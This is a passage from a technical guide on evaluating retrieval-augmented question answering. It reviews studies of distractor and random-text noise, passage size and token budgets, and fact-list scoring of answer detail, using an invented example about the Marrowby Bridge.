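The option to refuse caused some of the errors. When Llama 2 had the chat format and the longer limit but kept the original instruction, adding random text still raised its accuracy from 54.7 to 68.9 per cent. When it was given only the gold passage, just over half of its wrong outputs contained NO-RES, even though the passage contained the answer. Mazuryk and colleagues also tried a softer instruction that let the model say it was unsure. With that instruction, random text raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by about two points, while the other four models lost accuracy or barely changed.

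This is strong evidence against padding prompts with random text. It is weaker evidence about on-topic distractors, because Mazuryk and colleagues tested the revised prompt only with random passages. With the original prompt, they reproduced the heavy losses from distractors, but some of those losses may come from the same refusals and cut-off answers. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024.

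### Seven kinds of noise

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, divided noise more finely and also reported that some of it helps. They placed the gold passage in the middle of the retrieved text and tested six kinds of noise alongside it on seven sets of questions. The table gives the change in average accuracy from the gold-only condition, where both models averaged about 86.5 per cent.

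| Noise added to the gold passage | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims with supporting text | −41.0 points | −52.5 points |
| On the topic, without the answer | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| Spelling errors | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Off the topic | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Web addresses or code mixed into the text | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Random words | +3.3 | +1.7 |

The seventh kind is a question that contains a false assumption, such as one asking who hosted a World Cup that never took place. It tests how the model handles the question, so it doesn't belong in a test of retrieved passages.

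False claims did far more harm than anything else, which is a reason to test them separately from noise. The small effect of on-topic passages is harder to reconcile with the 19 points that Llama 2 lost in Cuconasu and colleagues' experiment, but the answer format probably explains much of the difference. Wu and colleagues turned every question into multiple choice, with the correct answer, two false answers and "Uncertain". This format hides the mistake that a distractor is meant to cause. For the Marrowby Bridge, the options might be 1931, 1913, 1921 and "Uncertain", so a model misled by the page on the Hallin Bridge could not answer 1954 and would have to choose something else.

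The evidence that random words help is also weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 7.5 points across eight models on RGB's questions. Most of it comes from Llama 2 13B, which rose from 29.3 to 72.3 per cent, while the other seven models gained 2.4 points on average. A score of 29 per cent is barely above guessing among four options, and such a large gain from meaningless words resembles the failure that Mazuryk and colleagues found in Llama 3. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to clearer reasoning and more standard answer formats. But when they compared outputs by hand, the reasoning was clearer with noise in 37 per cent of cases and without it in 31 per cent, and the format was better with noise in 26 per cent and without it in 23 per cent.

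### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies are compared by what they changed in the prompt.

| Study | Noise | How it enters the prompt | What else changes | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | On-topic | Replaces passages with the answer | Fewer copies of the evidence | ChatGPT loses 20 points |
| Cuconasu and colleagues | On-topic | Joins the gold passage | Length | Llama 2 loses 19 points with ten passages |
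| Cuconasu and colleagues | Random | Joins the gold passage | Length, and the rate of malformed answers | Llama 2 gains 2 points with 14 passages |
| Wu and colleagues | Random words | Joins the gold passage | Length, and perhaps the rate of malformed answers | Most models gain a few points |
| Muthyam | Random | Replaces retrieved passages | Loss of evidence | F1 falls from 0.548 to 0.442 |

Random text was harmful in some tests and harmless in others, depending on whether it replaced evidence, as it did in Muthyam's experiment. Muthyam doesn't report a noise-free average for the same settings, so the effect of the first 10 per cent of noise is unknown. The noise-free runs, grouped by the number of passages, averaged between 0.426 and 0.540, all below the 0.548 at 10 per cent noise. The two groups of runs used different mixtures of passage sizes, so this isn't good evidence that noise helped,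 but 0.548 still can't serve as a noise-free baseline.

On-topic passages, by contrast, lowered the average score in every one of these studies that used them. The size of the drop varied with the answer format and the prompt.

### Whether reasoning helps

*TRIO* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against the idea that working through the passages before answering helps a model notice mismatches, such as 1954 belonging to a different bridge. The paper compares its own system, also called TRIO, with several others, including Search-R1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to alternate between reasoning and searching. TRIO uses three separately trained models, one to write search queries, one to judge whether the evidence is sufficient and one to answer the question.

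For the noise test, Ren and colleagues replaced one or three of the top five passages with passages that the search component had ranked 998th to 1,000th. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on two sets of questions that require several facts. The clean scores come from the main experiment. DRAG is a system in which several copies of a model debate the evidence.

| System | MuSiQue: clean | One replaced | Three replaced | Bamboogle: clean | One replaced | Three replaced |
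|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 46.4 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| TRIO-8B | 18.6 | 17.1 | 13.5 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 40.0 |
| DRAG | 11.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 26.4 |

Search-R1 lost far more than the others, and the losses are too large to be chance, but the cause is less clear. Replacing passages removes evidence here too, which especially affects questions that need several facts. If the top five passages included two that a question needed, and Ren and colleagues replaced three of the five at random, both needed passages would remain in only one case in ten. Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the other systems had smaller losses with the same replacements, although losing passages does more harm to a system that relies on them more.

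Search-R1's losses also follow an odd pattern. On Bamboogle, it lost 27 points after the first replacement and only 3 more after the next two. On MuSiQue, it lost 3 points after the first, and the next two brought its score down to 1.4 per cent. That is lower than any other system's score in the test, including those of much weaker systems, which suggests that the search loop or the output format may have failed. Ren and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness. The data support that conclusion but not a broader claim that reasoning makes models more sensitive to noise, because Search-R1 was the only system of its kind in the noise test. R1-Searcher, a similar system in their main comparison, was not included.

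None of these experiments included the large reasoning models that companies now sell. Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on ordinary search results, which contain distractors only by accident. TRC Bench's noise test has too few questions to separate the leading models. Running the same model on the same prompts with its reasoning setting low and then high would test whether reasoning helps. Comparing two different systems, as Ren and colleagues did, mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference in training.

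### Length, position and missing evidence

Adding noise makes the prompt longer and can also move the gold passage away from the question. Cuconasu and colleagues tested Llama 2 with random and on-topic passages, placing the gold passage in three positions, so some of these effects can be separated. Accuracy with only the gold passage was 56.4 per cent. The table shows the runs with ten added passages.

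| Place of the gold passage | Ten random added | Ten on-topic added | Loss from adding random text | Further loss when the text is on-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the question | 55.8% | 37.2% | 0.6 points | 18.6 points |
| In the middle | 36.8% | 21.8% | 19.7 | 15.0 |
| Farthest from the question | 33.9% | 25.4% | 22.5 | 8.5 |

Adding ten random passages barely lowered Llama 2's score when the gold passage came last, but lowered it by more than 22 points when the gold passage came first, with the same questions and passages. A tester who used only one of these positions would conclude either that random text is harmless or that the model is severely sensitive to noise. This matters in practice because many systems list passages in order of rank, which puts the best one farthest from a question at the end of the prompt.

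The last column is the better measure of distraction, since the two runs it compares have inputs of about the same length, with the gold passage in the same position. It still varies from 8.5 to 18.6 points. When the gold passage is far from the question, random text alone already makes the model miss many of the questions that a distractor could have made it miss. These runs used the prompt that Mazuryk and colleagues criticised, so the sizes of the effects shouldn't be applied to other models, but the method of separating the effects works with any model.

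Long prompts can also lose text if the system truncates them. When Muthyam raised the number of passages from three to five, the share of prompts containing the answer rose from 75 to 80 per cent, but mean F1 fell from 0.540 to 0.426. Muthyam suggests that the extra text overloaded the model, but truncation is another possible explanation. The average input grew from 341 to 470 tokens, the system cut inputs off at 512, and the question came after the passages. If it cut from the end, as is usual, some of the longest prompts would have lost their question. Cuconasu and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding every combination that exceeded a model's limit.

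### A design that keeps them apart

A better test holds prompt length constant and changes only the kind of noise. Each prompt has five passages of about 100 tokens. One is the gold passage, and the tester varies the other four.

| Condition | Passages in the prompt | Runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | 1 |
| Gold-only | The gold passage | 1 |
| Unrelated text | Gold and four unrelated passages | 3 |
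| Mixture | Gold, two distractors and two unrelated passages | 3 |
| Distractors | Gold and four distractors | 3 |
| No evidence | Four distractors and one unrelated passage | 1 |

Each condition with three runs puts the gold passage first, then third, then last. The other passages keep their order, and each distractor replaces an unrelated passage of the same length. The test uses 385 questions, the number given earlier for detecting a drop of 6 points, and requires 4,620 answers in total, which is manageable for short questions.

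The difference between the gold-only and unrelated-text scores then shows how much a longer prompt lowers the score. The difference between the unrelated-text and distractor scores at each position shows how much distraction lowers it. Comparing the three positions within a condition shows the effect of order. If distractors lower the score by 15 points when the gold passage is first and by 2 when it is last, averaging the three positions would hide the most useful result, because the operator could reduce the loss by reversing the order of the passages.

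Before the runs, someone has to label each prompt by whether it contains sufficient evidence for an answer, as Joren and colleagues define it. The passage labeled gold may lack the name of the bridge because the document was split badly, and a supposed distractor may contain the answer in other words. The tester should repair such prompts or score them separately. A single accuracy figure for prompts with and without sufficient evidence would reward a model for guessing.

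The instruction has to let the model abstain, or the no-evidence condition can't be scored fairly. But Mazuryk and colleagues' results show that this option can make a model refuse questions it should answer. The tester should therefore try at least two wordings on a small sample, allow enough tokens for a full sentence, and confirm that the model does well in the gold-only condition before adding noise. If a model refuses a third of the questions when given only the council record, the prompt needs revising.

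Wrong answers should also be sorted by type. An answer of 1954 means the page on the Hallin Bridge misled the model. A reply that the passages don't give the year means the model overlooked the evidence or refused too readily. An answer that stops mid-sentence suggests a problem with the output limit, and a row of underscores suggests a problem with the format. Only the first type is clear evidence of distraction, and counting each type would have revealed the problem with Llama 3 immediately.

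Many systems give the model more to sort through than five short passages. OpenAI's file-search tool, for instance, returns up to 20 passages by default. The tester should therefore repeat the unrelated-text and distractor conditions with passages of the same number and length as in the real system. Where possible, the distractors should also come from that system's own search results, because a model that copes with invented pages about neighbouring bridges may still confuse two versions of the same company policy.

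## Testing the size of the retrieved passages

The noise test in the last section used passages of about 100 tokens. In a real system, the operator chooses the passage length, which affects both the search and the model.

### From single statements to whole documents

The town history of Marrowby could reach the model in any of these forms:

| Unit | How the opening might appear | What it gains | What it loses |
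|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The Marrowby Bridge opened to traffic in May 1931." | Almost no padding, and every name in full | Reasons and sequence |
| Sentence | "It opened three years later, in May 1931." | Little padding, original wording | The name behind "it" |
| Paragraph | The opening, together with the start of work in 1928 | The name and the nearby events | Some precision, since it has two dates |
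| Document | All 600 words of the history | The whole story | Prominence, since the year is one detail among many |
| Summary | "Marrowby built a bridge around 1930 and later widened it." | An overview in a few words | The exact year |

Long passages fail because they surround the evidence with other material. An embedding index stores a single list of numbers for the whole history, which may match a question about the bridge poorly because the history also covers the market and the church. If the search does find the history, the model still has to pick out the right date.

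Short units fail because they leave out context needed to find and interpret them. The sentence in the table contains neither "Marrowby" nor "bridge", so the search may miss it. If the prompt includes both that sentence and "It opened in 1954" from the page on the Hallin Bridge, the model has no way to match the dates to the bridges.

Statements are meant to be short units that avoid this problem. *Dense X Retrieval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls them "propositions" and defines them as distinct pieces of meaning that can't be split further and that make sense on their own. The study divided English Wikipedia into 41 million passages averaging 58.5 words, 114 million sentences averaging 21 words and 257 million statements averaging 11.2 words, so the statement index has about six times as many entries as the passage index.

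A small language model trained on examples from GPT-4 wrote the statements. The researchers checked the 445 statements it produced from 50 passages and found that 14 didn't stand alone and 6 weren't fully supported by the source. At that rate, the full index would contain about 3.5 million statements that Wikipedia doesn't fully support. Rewriting can therefore add misinformation to an accurate collection, so a tester should compare a sample of statements with their sources before blaming the model for a false answer.

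Summaries carry the same risk and also drop details. In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Retrieval for Long-Document RAG*, Jung and Wang (2026) summarised the retrieved text before passing it to the model. In one typical setting on Natural Questions, F1 fell from 0.44 to 0.32. Those questions mostly ask for short facts, so the result is weak evidence about broad questions, where a summary should do better.

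It is possible to measure how often a split separates a name from its pronoun before building any search. de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero (2026), in *Adaptive Chunking*, use a model to pair each pronoun with the name it refers to, then count the pairs that a passage boundary separates:

references kept = 1 − (separated pairs ÷ all pairs)

Their own splitter, with a target size of 1,100 tokens, kept 99 per cent of the pairs together. Their tool for finding pairs works only in English.

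### A fixed token budget

Many tests compare passage sizes by retrieving the same number of passages at each size. Five passages of 600 tokens give the model 3,000 tokens, while five statements of 30 tokens give it 150, so the long passages are more likely to contain the answer simply because there is twenty times as much text. A fair comparison fixes the number of tokens:

number of passages = token budget ÷ tokens per passage

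A budget of 600 tokens holds one 600-token passage or twenty 30-token statements. If the long passage is an extract from the town history that gives the opening year in one 20-token sentence, about 3 per cent of the prompt is evidence. If two of the twenty statements give the year, one from the council record and one from the history, evidence makes up 60 of the 600 tokens, or 10 per cent. Retrieval is also easier with short statements, because a statement with the year can rank anywhere in the top twenty, while the long passage has to rank first.

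The statements have drawbacks too. The other eighteen statements all matched the question closely, so several may give the opening years of other bridges. If the question is how Marrowby came to have a bridge, the extract gives the events in order, while the statements may leave out what connected the design contest to the start of work.

The budget should cover everything the system adds to a passage. If it puts a 10-token title and source in front of each one, a 30-token statement takes 40 tokens and only fifteen fit. The rule for filling the budget also matters. *NativeScope* (2026) adds passages in order of rank, removes overlapping text and stops at the first passage that would take the total above 1,024 tokens. A system with 800-token passages then gets one passage and leaves 224 tokens unused, whereas a system with 30-token statements gets 34 and leaves 4. Chen, Wang and colleagues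 instead cut the text off at the limit, which uses the whole budget but can cut an answer in half. Since both rules can distort the comparison, the tester should report how many tokens the model received.

Some systems search with short units and then add neighbouring text, which must be included when measuring passage size. *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (2026) scored search in legal texts by the number of correct citations recovered per 1,000 words. At the section level, splitting the law at its numbered items recovered 3.25 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 1.10 for plain 100-word passages. The choice of unit remained the main influence on efficiency whether or not the score counted the added text. A score per 1,000 words favours a system that returns one correct line and misses the rest, so it needs to be read alongside the share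 of all citations found.

The best amount of retrieved text also depends on how answers are scored. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) varied the splitting method, the passage size and the total amount of text, using Natural Questions and a model with 8 billion parameters. Answer quality fell once the prompt held more than about 2,500 tokens of retrieved text. Scores for meaning were highest with little text, while exact-match scores were highest with more. Overlap between passages brought no measurable benefit, so it is worth testing whether a default like OpenAI's 400-token overlap justifies the extra indexing. A tester should try at least two amounts of text, including the amount the real system uses.

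### Separating the search from the model

Splitting the documents differently changes the index, the ranking and the prompt all at once. Muthyam built a separate index for each passage size for this reason. To find out how much of a difference comes from the model, the tester can leave out the search and give the model the same evidence cut in different ways, for example a 600-token extract from the town history:

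| Version | What the model receives | What a change from the version above shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The extract as one passage | (starting point) |
| 2 | Each sentence as a separate passage, in the original order | The effect of the boundaries |
| 3 | The same separate sentences, shuffled | The effect of losing the order |
| 4 | The shuffled sentences with names in place of pronouns | How much of that loss came from missing names |

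The facts stay the same throughout, and the length varies only by a few tokens for the names. This avoids the effects of prompt length, which the noise tests had to separate out.

A lower score on version 3 isn't always caused by a fault in the model. After shuffling, "It opened three years later, in May 1931" may follow a sentence about the town hall, and a careful reader would then abstain. As in the noise tests, a person should check that each version contains enough evidence to answer the question. If splitting the text has removed that evidence, the operator should fix the splitting.

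In the opposite test, the tester indexes the collection as statements, sentences or passages, but always gives the model the full passage that contains the match. Any difference in the answers then comes from which passages the search found.

### Which questions favour short passages

*Dense X Retrieval*, an early systematic comparison of retrieval units, used a fixed token budget. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested four embedding models on five question sets, with Llama 2 7B writing the answers. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches with 500 tokens of retrieved text. Without retrieved text, Llama 2 scored 28.6.

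| Embedding model | Passages | Sentences | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.6 |
| Contriever | 34.1 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| DPR | 34.3 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| GTR | 38.5 | 40.1 | 41.3 |

Retrieving statements instead of passages raised scores by 2.7 to 4.1 points. Retrieving plain sentences gave more than half of that gain in every row, without rewriting the text or risking the addition of false claims.

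The gain also depends on the questions. With GTR, the strongest of the four, searching by statement made almost no difference on Natural Questions (33.8 against 33.9 for passages) but added almost 6 points on SQuAD, whose questions people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. In a separate analysis of questions about named entities, searching by statement helped most when the entity appeared rarely in Wikipedia. This is plausible because a passage that mentions an obscure person once is mostly about something else.

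Much of the benefit seems to come from the search. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested the search separately, using each unit to search but always returning ordinary passages. When the search used statements, the share of questions whose answer appeared in the top five passages rose from 65.2 to 68.0 per cent with GTR and from 43.0 to 52.7 per cent with Contriever. A separate answering model also improved, although it always received ordinary passages. They didn't test Llama 2 with the search held fixed and only the form of the text varied, so their results don't establish that it answers better from statements than from passages.

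The advantage in finding answers was largest with 100 to 200 words of retrieved text, and the results for the three units grew closer as the amount approached 500 words. A system that sends the model 16,000 tokens, as OpenAI's defaults allow, probably has much less to gain.

Later results are less favourable to statements. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) compared ways of splitting text on several collections. With one embedding model, Jina-v2, statements averaged a retrieval score of 0.415 over six collections, below sentences (0.438) and fixed-size passages (0.434). Statements came first on two of the six and last on a collection of Covid-19 research, where they scored 0.555 and sentences 0.665. But statements did better than sentences in a test of searching within a single document, scoring 0.396 against 0.309.

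The average obscures even more in Stepanyan and McDermott's *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026), which used 250 queries, 25 from each of ten sources, and split a collection of biomedical papers into passages of between 64 and 2,048 tokens. For each pair of sizes, a language model compared the two passages at each rank from first to fifth, and chose the more helpful one or declared a tie. Over all queries, every size won between 48.4 and 51.6 per cent of its comparisons, so size appears to matter little on average.

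Sorting the queries by type gave a different result. On exam-style and other fact-heavy questions, 128-token passages did best, and longer ones did steadily worse. On scientific queries, the win rate kept rising as passages grew to 2,048 tokens. No length was clearly best for conversational and keyword queries.

An invented example shows how such effects cancel out. The set had 50 exam-style queries, 75 scientific ones and 125 others. If short passages won 60 per cent of comparisons on the exam questions, 43 per cent on the scientific queries and 50 per cent on the rest, their average would be

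(50 × 60 + 75 × 43 + 125 × 50) ÷ 250 = 49.9 per cent

Average win rates also make differences between sizes hard to see, because every win for one size is a loss for another, so the rates for all sizes must average about 50 per cent. Ties were also common, and if Stepanyan and McDermott counted each tie as half a win, the ties pulled every size's win rate closer to 50 per cent.

The result for exam questions is more convincing than the one for scientific queries, because the 128-token passages won even though the 2,048-token passages had sixteen times as much text. On scientific queries, the long passages may have won just because they contained more, and a comparison at equal tokens could reverse the result. Some of those queries were article titles rather than questions, so a judge might reasonably prefer whichever passage offered more background. The judge agreed with human annotators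 on 87 of 100 comparisons, but nobody tested whether the preferred passages led to better answers.

Testers should therefore label the questions by type before trying different passage sizes, and report the results for each type separately. A company whose users ask mostly for dates and part numbers shouldn't choose its passage size from an average that includes requests for explanations.

### Choosing the size for each question

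If the best size depends on the question, a system could choose it when the question arrives. *Mix-of-Granularity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) splits medical texts into passages of five sizes, each double the one before. A small neural network, the router, gives each size a weight based on the question. The system scores each of the smallest pieces by adding up the keyword-search scores of the passages that contain it, each multiplied by the weight for its size. It then picks the piece with the highest score and returns the passage around it at the size with the highest weight. A good router would choose a small size for a question about the year the Marrowby Bridge opened and a larger one for a question about how the town came to build it.

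The router learns from questions with known answers. For each question, the training procedure finds the best passage at every size and measures how similar that passage is to the correct answer. The size with the closest match gets a target weight of 0.8, the second closest gets 0.2 and the others get 0.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on five sets of medical multiple-choice questions. They compared it with MedRAG, a system with one fixed passage size, and with the models answering without retrieved passages. The table gives average accuracy.

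| Model | No passages | Fixed size | Size chosen per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM3 | 39.1% | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 64.8% | 66.3% |
| InternLM | 59.1% | 54.3% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3 | 63.9% | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen1.5 | 38.5% | 45.6% | 51.7% |

The gains over the fixed size range from 1.2 to 7.5 points. The three models in the middle did worse with fixed-size passages than with no passages, so much of their gain only made up for that loss. Compared with no passages, they gained 0.6 to 2.6 points. The published margins imply a standard error of roughly 1.7 points for each average, so these gains are too small to separate from chance without question-by-question results.

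It is also unclear how much the router's choice of passage size contributed. The system always passed on two passages, whatever their size, so the amount of text could vary sixteenfold between questions. The fixed size used for comparison was the second smallest of the five, and another might have done as well as the router. A fair test would run all five fixed sizes with the same token budget and compare the router with the best one.

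Jung and Wang's UMG-RAG needs no training. It splits documents into passages of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 sentences and searches each size twice, once with an embedding index and once with SPLADE, a trained model that matches words. That makes ten searches, each of which keeps its 100 best passages. The system standardises each search's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and then turns them into shares that add up to 1:

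p = exp(standardised score) ÷ sum of exp(standardised score) over the 100 passages

It measures how evenly the shares are spread, and gives more weight to searches with a clear favourite:

uncertainty H = −(sum of p × log p) ÷ log 100

weight w = (1 − H) ÷ sum of (1 − H) over the ten searches

H is 1 when all 100 passages have equal shares and approaches 0 when one passage has nearly everything. Finally, the system combines the searches and penalises length:

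passage score = (sum of w × p over the searches that found it) ÷ √(length in tokens)

The model receives the five passages with the highest scores. Because of the square root, a passage four times as long needs twice the support to rank equally.

If there were only two searches with three passages each, shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the first would make 1 − H equal to 0.42, and shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the second would make it 0.01. The first search would then get about 98 per cent of the weight. But a search can give by far the largest share to the wrong passage. If only the travel page contained every word of the question about the Marrowby Bridge, a keyword search would give it a much larger share than the other passages, and the system would move 1913 up the ranking.

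A second version, UMGP-RAG, uses the short passages only to locate the evidence. When a passage of two or four sentences ranks highly, the system replaces it with the eight-sentence passage around it. It also skips any passage that mostly repeats one already chosen. The paper's text includes the length penalty in the final ranking, but its pseudocode leaves it out.

Jung and Wang compared UMG-RAG and UMGP-RAG with a simple hybrid that merges embedding and keyword results by a fixed rule. They used two sets of questions, three embedding models and two small answering models, for a total of twelve comparisons. UMG-RAG scored higher than the hybrid on F1 in six comparisons and lower in six. UMGP-RAG scored higher in all twelve, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Weighting by uncertainty brought no consistent benefit by itself, and the improvement came with adding surrounding sentences and removing repeats.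 Applying those two steps to the simple hybrid would show whether the weighting is needed.

All these systems passed five passages to the model, with no fixed token budget, which also makes the retrieval scores misleading. With one embedding model on Natural Questions, the five passages from LongRAG, a system that retrieves large units, contained the answer text for 91 per cent of questions, compared with 88 per cent for UMGP-RAG. But Qwen2.5 3B answered better with UMGP-RAG's passages, scoring an F1 of 0.51 against 0.46 with LongRAG's. UMGP-RAG's search was also slower, taking 5.4 seconds per question against 1.6 for the hybrid and 0.15 for standard retrieval. Its shorter prompt saved only about 0.4 seconds of writing time compared with standard retrieval.

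Using several passage sizes requires computing an embedding for every passage at every size. *FreeChunker* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by encoding each sentence once and training a second model to estimate the embeddings of longer spans from the sentence embeddings. The estimates were very close for a small embedding model but less accurate for larger ones, so a tester should compare them with the real embeddings before relying on them.

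De Moura Júnior and colleagues choose a splitting method for each document instead of each question. On 33 documents with three questions each, answer correctness was 72 per cent, against 62 to 64 per cent for two common splitters. But their own 1,100-token splitter scored almost as well as the adaptive choice on passage quality (90.7 against 91.1 per cent), and they didn't compare the two on answer correctness. The gain may therefore come mostly from a better splitter rather than from choosing among several.

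In *GRASP* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the model itself decides how much to read. It can search single sentences by meaning or by keyword, and open the full paragraph around any sentence it finds. Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with this reward for each attempt:

reward = answer F1 + 0.7 × reading score + 0.15 × search score + 0.15 × speed score

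The reading score is high when the model opens the gold paragraphs and no others. The search score is 1 if both kinds of search find a gold paragraph. The speed score rewards using fewer turns, but only if the answer's F1 is above 0.5, so the model can't earn it by guessing early.

The table gives the percentage of exact matches on 500 questions from each of three sets that require several facts.

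| System | What a search returns | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hybrid search | Paragraphs | 37 | 27 | 13 |
| Search-R1 | Paragraphs | 45 | 45 | 22 |
| GRASP's tools, untrained model | Sentences | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| GRASP | Sentences | 53 | 52 | 23 |

The same tools did worse than a single search until the model learned to use them. GRASP beat Search-R1 by 7 or 8 points on the first two sets and by 1 point, or about five questions, on MuSiQue. Search-R1 also had no keyword search and was trained with a different reward, so we can't attribute the lead to passage size alone.

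Gandhi and colleagues tested passage size by training a version of the model whose searches returned whole paragraphs instead of sentences. Exact matches on HotpotQA fell from 51.0 to 38.8 per cent. They report that this version wrote vaguer follow-up searches, often repeating the original question with one new name added, because each paragraph offered so many possible leads. However, this version had no paragraphs left to open, so they also set the reading score to zero, which removed 0.7 of a maximum reward of 2.0. The 12-point drop therefore combines the effects of both changes. Scoring the returned paragraphs against the gold ones would have kept a similar reward and given a better estimate of the effect of returning sentences.

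## Testing whether the answer has the right level of detail

Even with good passages, a model can give too much or too little detail. Its answer should be precise when the question is precise, and should combine facts from different places when the question is broad. If the passages support only "around 1930", the model should give that instead of guessing a year. TRC Bench, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, can't show whether a model does this, because the prompt in its noise test limits the model to the answer alone.

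### Several questions about the same documents

To test this ability, the tester keeps the documents the same and varies the breadth of the questions. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, used a language model to write such questions in quantity. The model first extracted the entities (people, places and things) in a collection and the relations between them. It then wrote some questions about a single entity, some about a relation, and some about a large group of connected entities.

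In the bridge example, suppose the town history also mentions a 1924 flood that destroyed the ferry landing, and a county grant that paid half the cost. For each question, the tester lists the facts a good answer must contain and those it may contain.

| Question | Passages | Must contain | May contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did the Marrowby Bridge open? | Council record and town history | 1931 | The month |
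| How did Marrowby come to have a bridge? | Council record and town history | The flood, the design contest, the start of work, the opening | The county grant, the month of opening |
| In what year did the Marrowby Bridge open? | Only a summary: "Marrowby built a bridge around 1930 and later widened it." | Around 1930 | A remark that the passages don't give the exact year |

A model that always writes a paragraph will do well on the broad question and badly on the narrow one, but its average score may look acceptable. The tester should therefore also count the document sets for which the model answered every question at the right level.

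### Scoring three answers to the broad question

Three measures describe how well an answer fits its list:

recall = must-contain facts in the answer ÷ must-contain facts on the list

precision = statements that give a listed fact ÷ all statements in the answer

facts per statement = different listed facts in the answer ÷ all statements in the answer

A statement is a single claim, such as "work began in 1928". Precision and facts per statement differ when an answer repeats itself, because a repeated fact still counts towards precision but adds no new fact.

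Suppose three models explain how Marrowby got its bridge. The terse answer is "It opened one in 1931." The fitting answer is "After a flood destroyed the ferry landing in 1924, Marrowby held a design contest in 1926. Work began in 1928, with the county paying half the cost, and the bridge opened in 1931." The overlong answer gives all six listed facts, repeats three of them in a closing summary, and adds eleven statements about the market, the church and the 1967 widening.

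A single score can combine recall and precision, with β setting how many times as important recall is:

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

| Answer | Statements | Recall | Precision | Facts per statement | F with β = 1 | F with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Fitting | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overlong | 20 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.96 |

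Recall alone can't distinguish the fitting answer from the overlong one, and the combined score, F, barely does with β at 5. If a model gave the five-statement answer to the narrow question, which asks only for the opening year, four of the five statements would be unnecessary and precision would be 0.2. F would still be 0.87 with β at 5. With β at 1 it would be 0.33, which is a more sensible score.

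### Fact lists in practice

In 2003, Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, used lists of this kind in a pilot test with 25 questions, such as who Colin Powell is, and eight sets of answers. Voorhees set β at 5 and called the value arbitrary. The assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer, so the test used length as a rough substitute for precision. Each listed fact in the answer, whether essential or optional, earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces:

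precision = 100 × listed facts in the answer ÷ characters in the answer (at most 1)

This rule catches only heavy padding. The fitting answer about the bridge has five listed facts and about 150 characters, so it could grow to more than three times its length without losing a point. The stricter measure is now practical because language models can split an answer into statements, as the small model in *Dense X Retrieval* did with Wikipedia. The tester should check a sample of the splits by hand, since a model that splits the padding more finely than the facts will lower the precision.

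The choice of β determined which system ranked first. With β at 5, the top system wrote 936 characters on average, but when Voorhees gave precision more weight, a system that averaged 165 characters ranked first. The right β depends on what users want, so the tester should choose it before seeing any results.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, revived fact lists for RAG. Its 2024 RAG track used 301 questions from Bing's search logs that called for many-sided answers, and capped each answer at 400 words. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to list up to 20 facts per question from relevant passages, label each as vital or merely useful, and mark which ones each answer contained. The main score is the share of vital facts that the answer fully contains. This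 score doesn't measure precision, so only the word limit discourages padding.

The automatic scores ranked systems much as human assessors did. On 36 questions for which assessors had edited the lists and marked the answers, the two rankings of 45 sets of answers had a Kendall correlation of 0.89. On single questions the correlation averaged only 0.49, rising to 0.66 when GPT-4o marked the answers against the edited lists. The method is therefore good enough to compare systems over many questions, but not to judge a single answer. Assessors took about an hour per question to edit a list, compared with two and a half hours to write one from scratch.

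Unedited lists also favour longer answers. On the same 36 questions, GPT-4o's unedited lists had about 12 vital facts each, while the edited lists had about 9. So an answer that includes everything a person would consider essential could still lose a quarter of the marks.

The 2025 track came closer to testing synthesis. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes 105 requests of several sentences each. One asks how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and how equipment and training change the popularity of different sports. The organisers divided each request into smaller topics and added a second score, the share of topics on which an answer fully contains at least one listed fact.

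Comparing the two scores shows whether an answer is shallow or narrow. In the fully manual assessment, which covered 22 requests, the best system touched on 70 per cent of the topics but gave only 39 per cent of the vital facts, so its answers were broad but shallow. Some omissions are unavoidable in 400 words, so a low score for vital facts doesn't prove that the system misjudged the detail wanted. To find out whether it did, a tester should check that a good answer fits within the limit.

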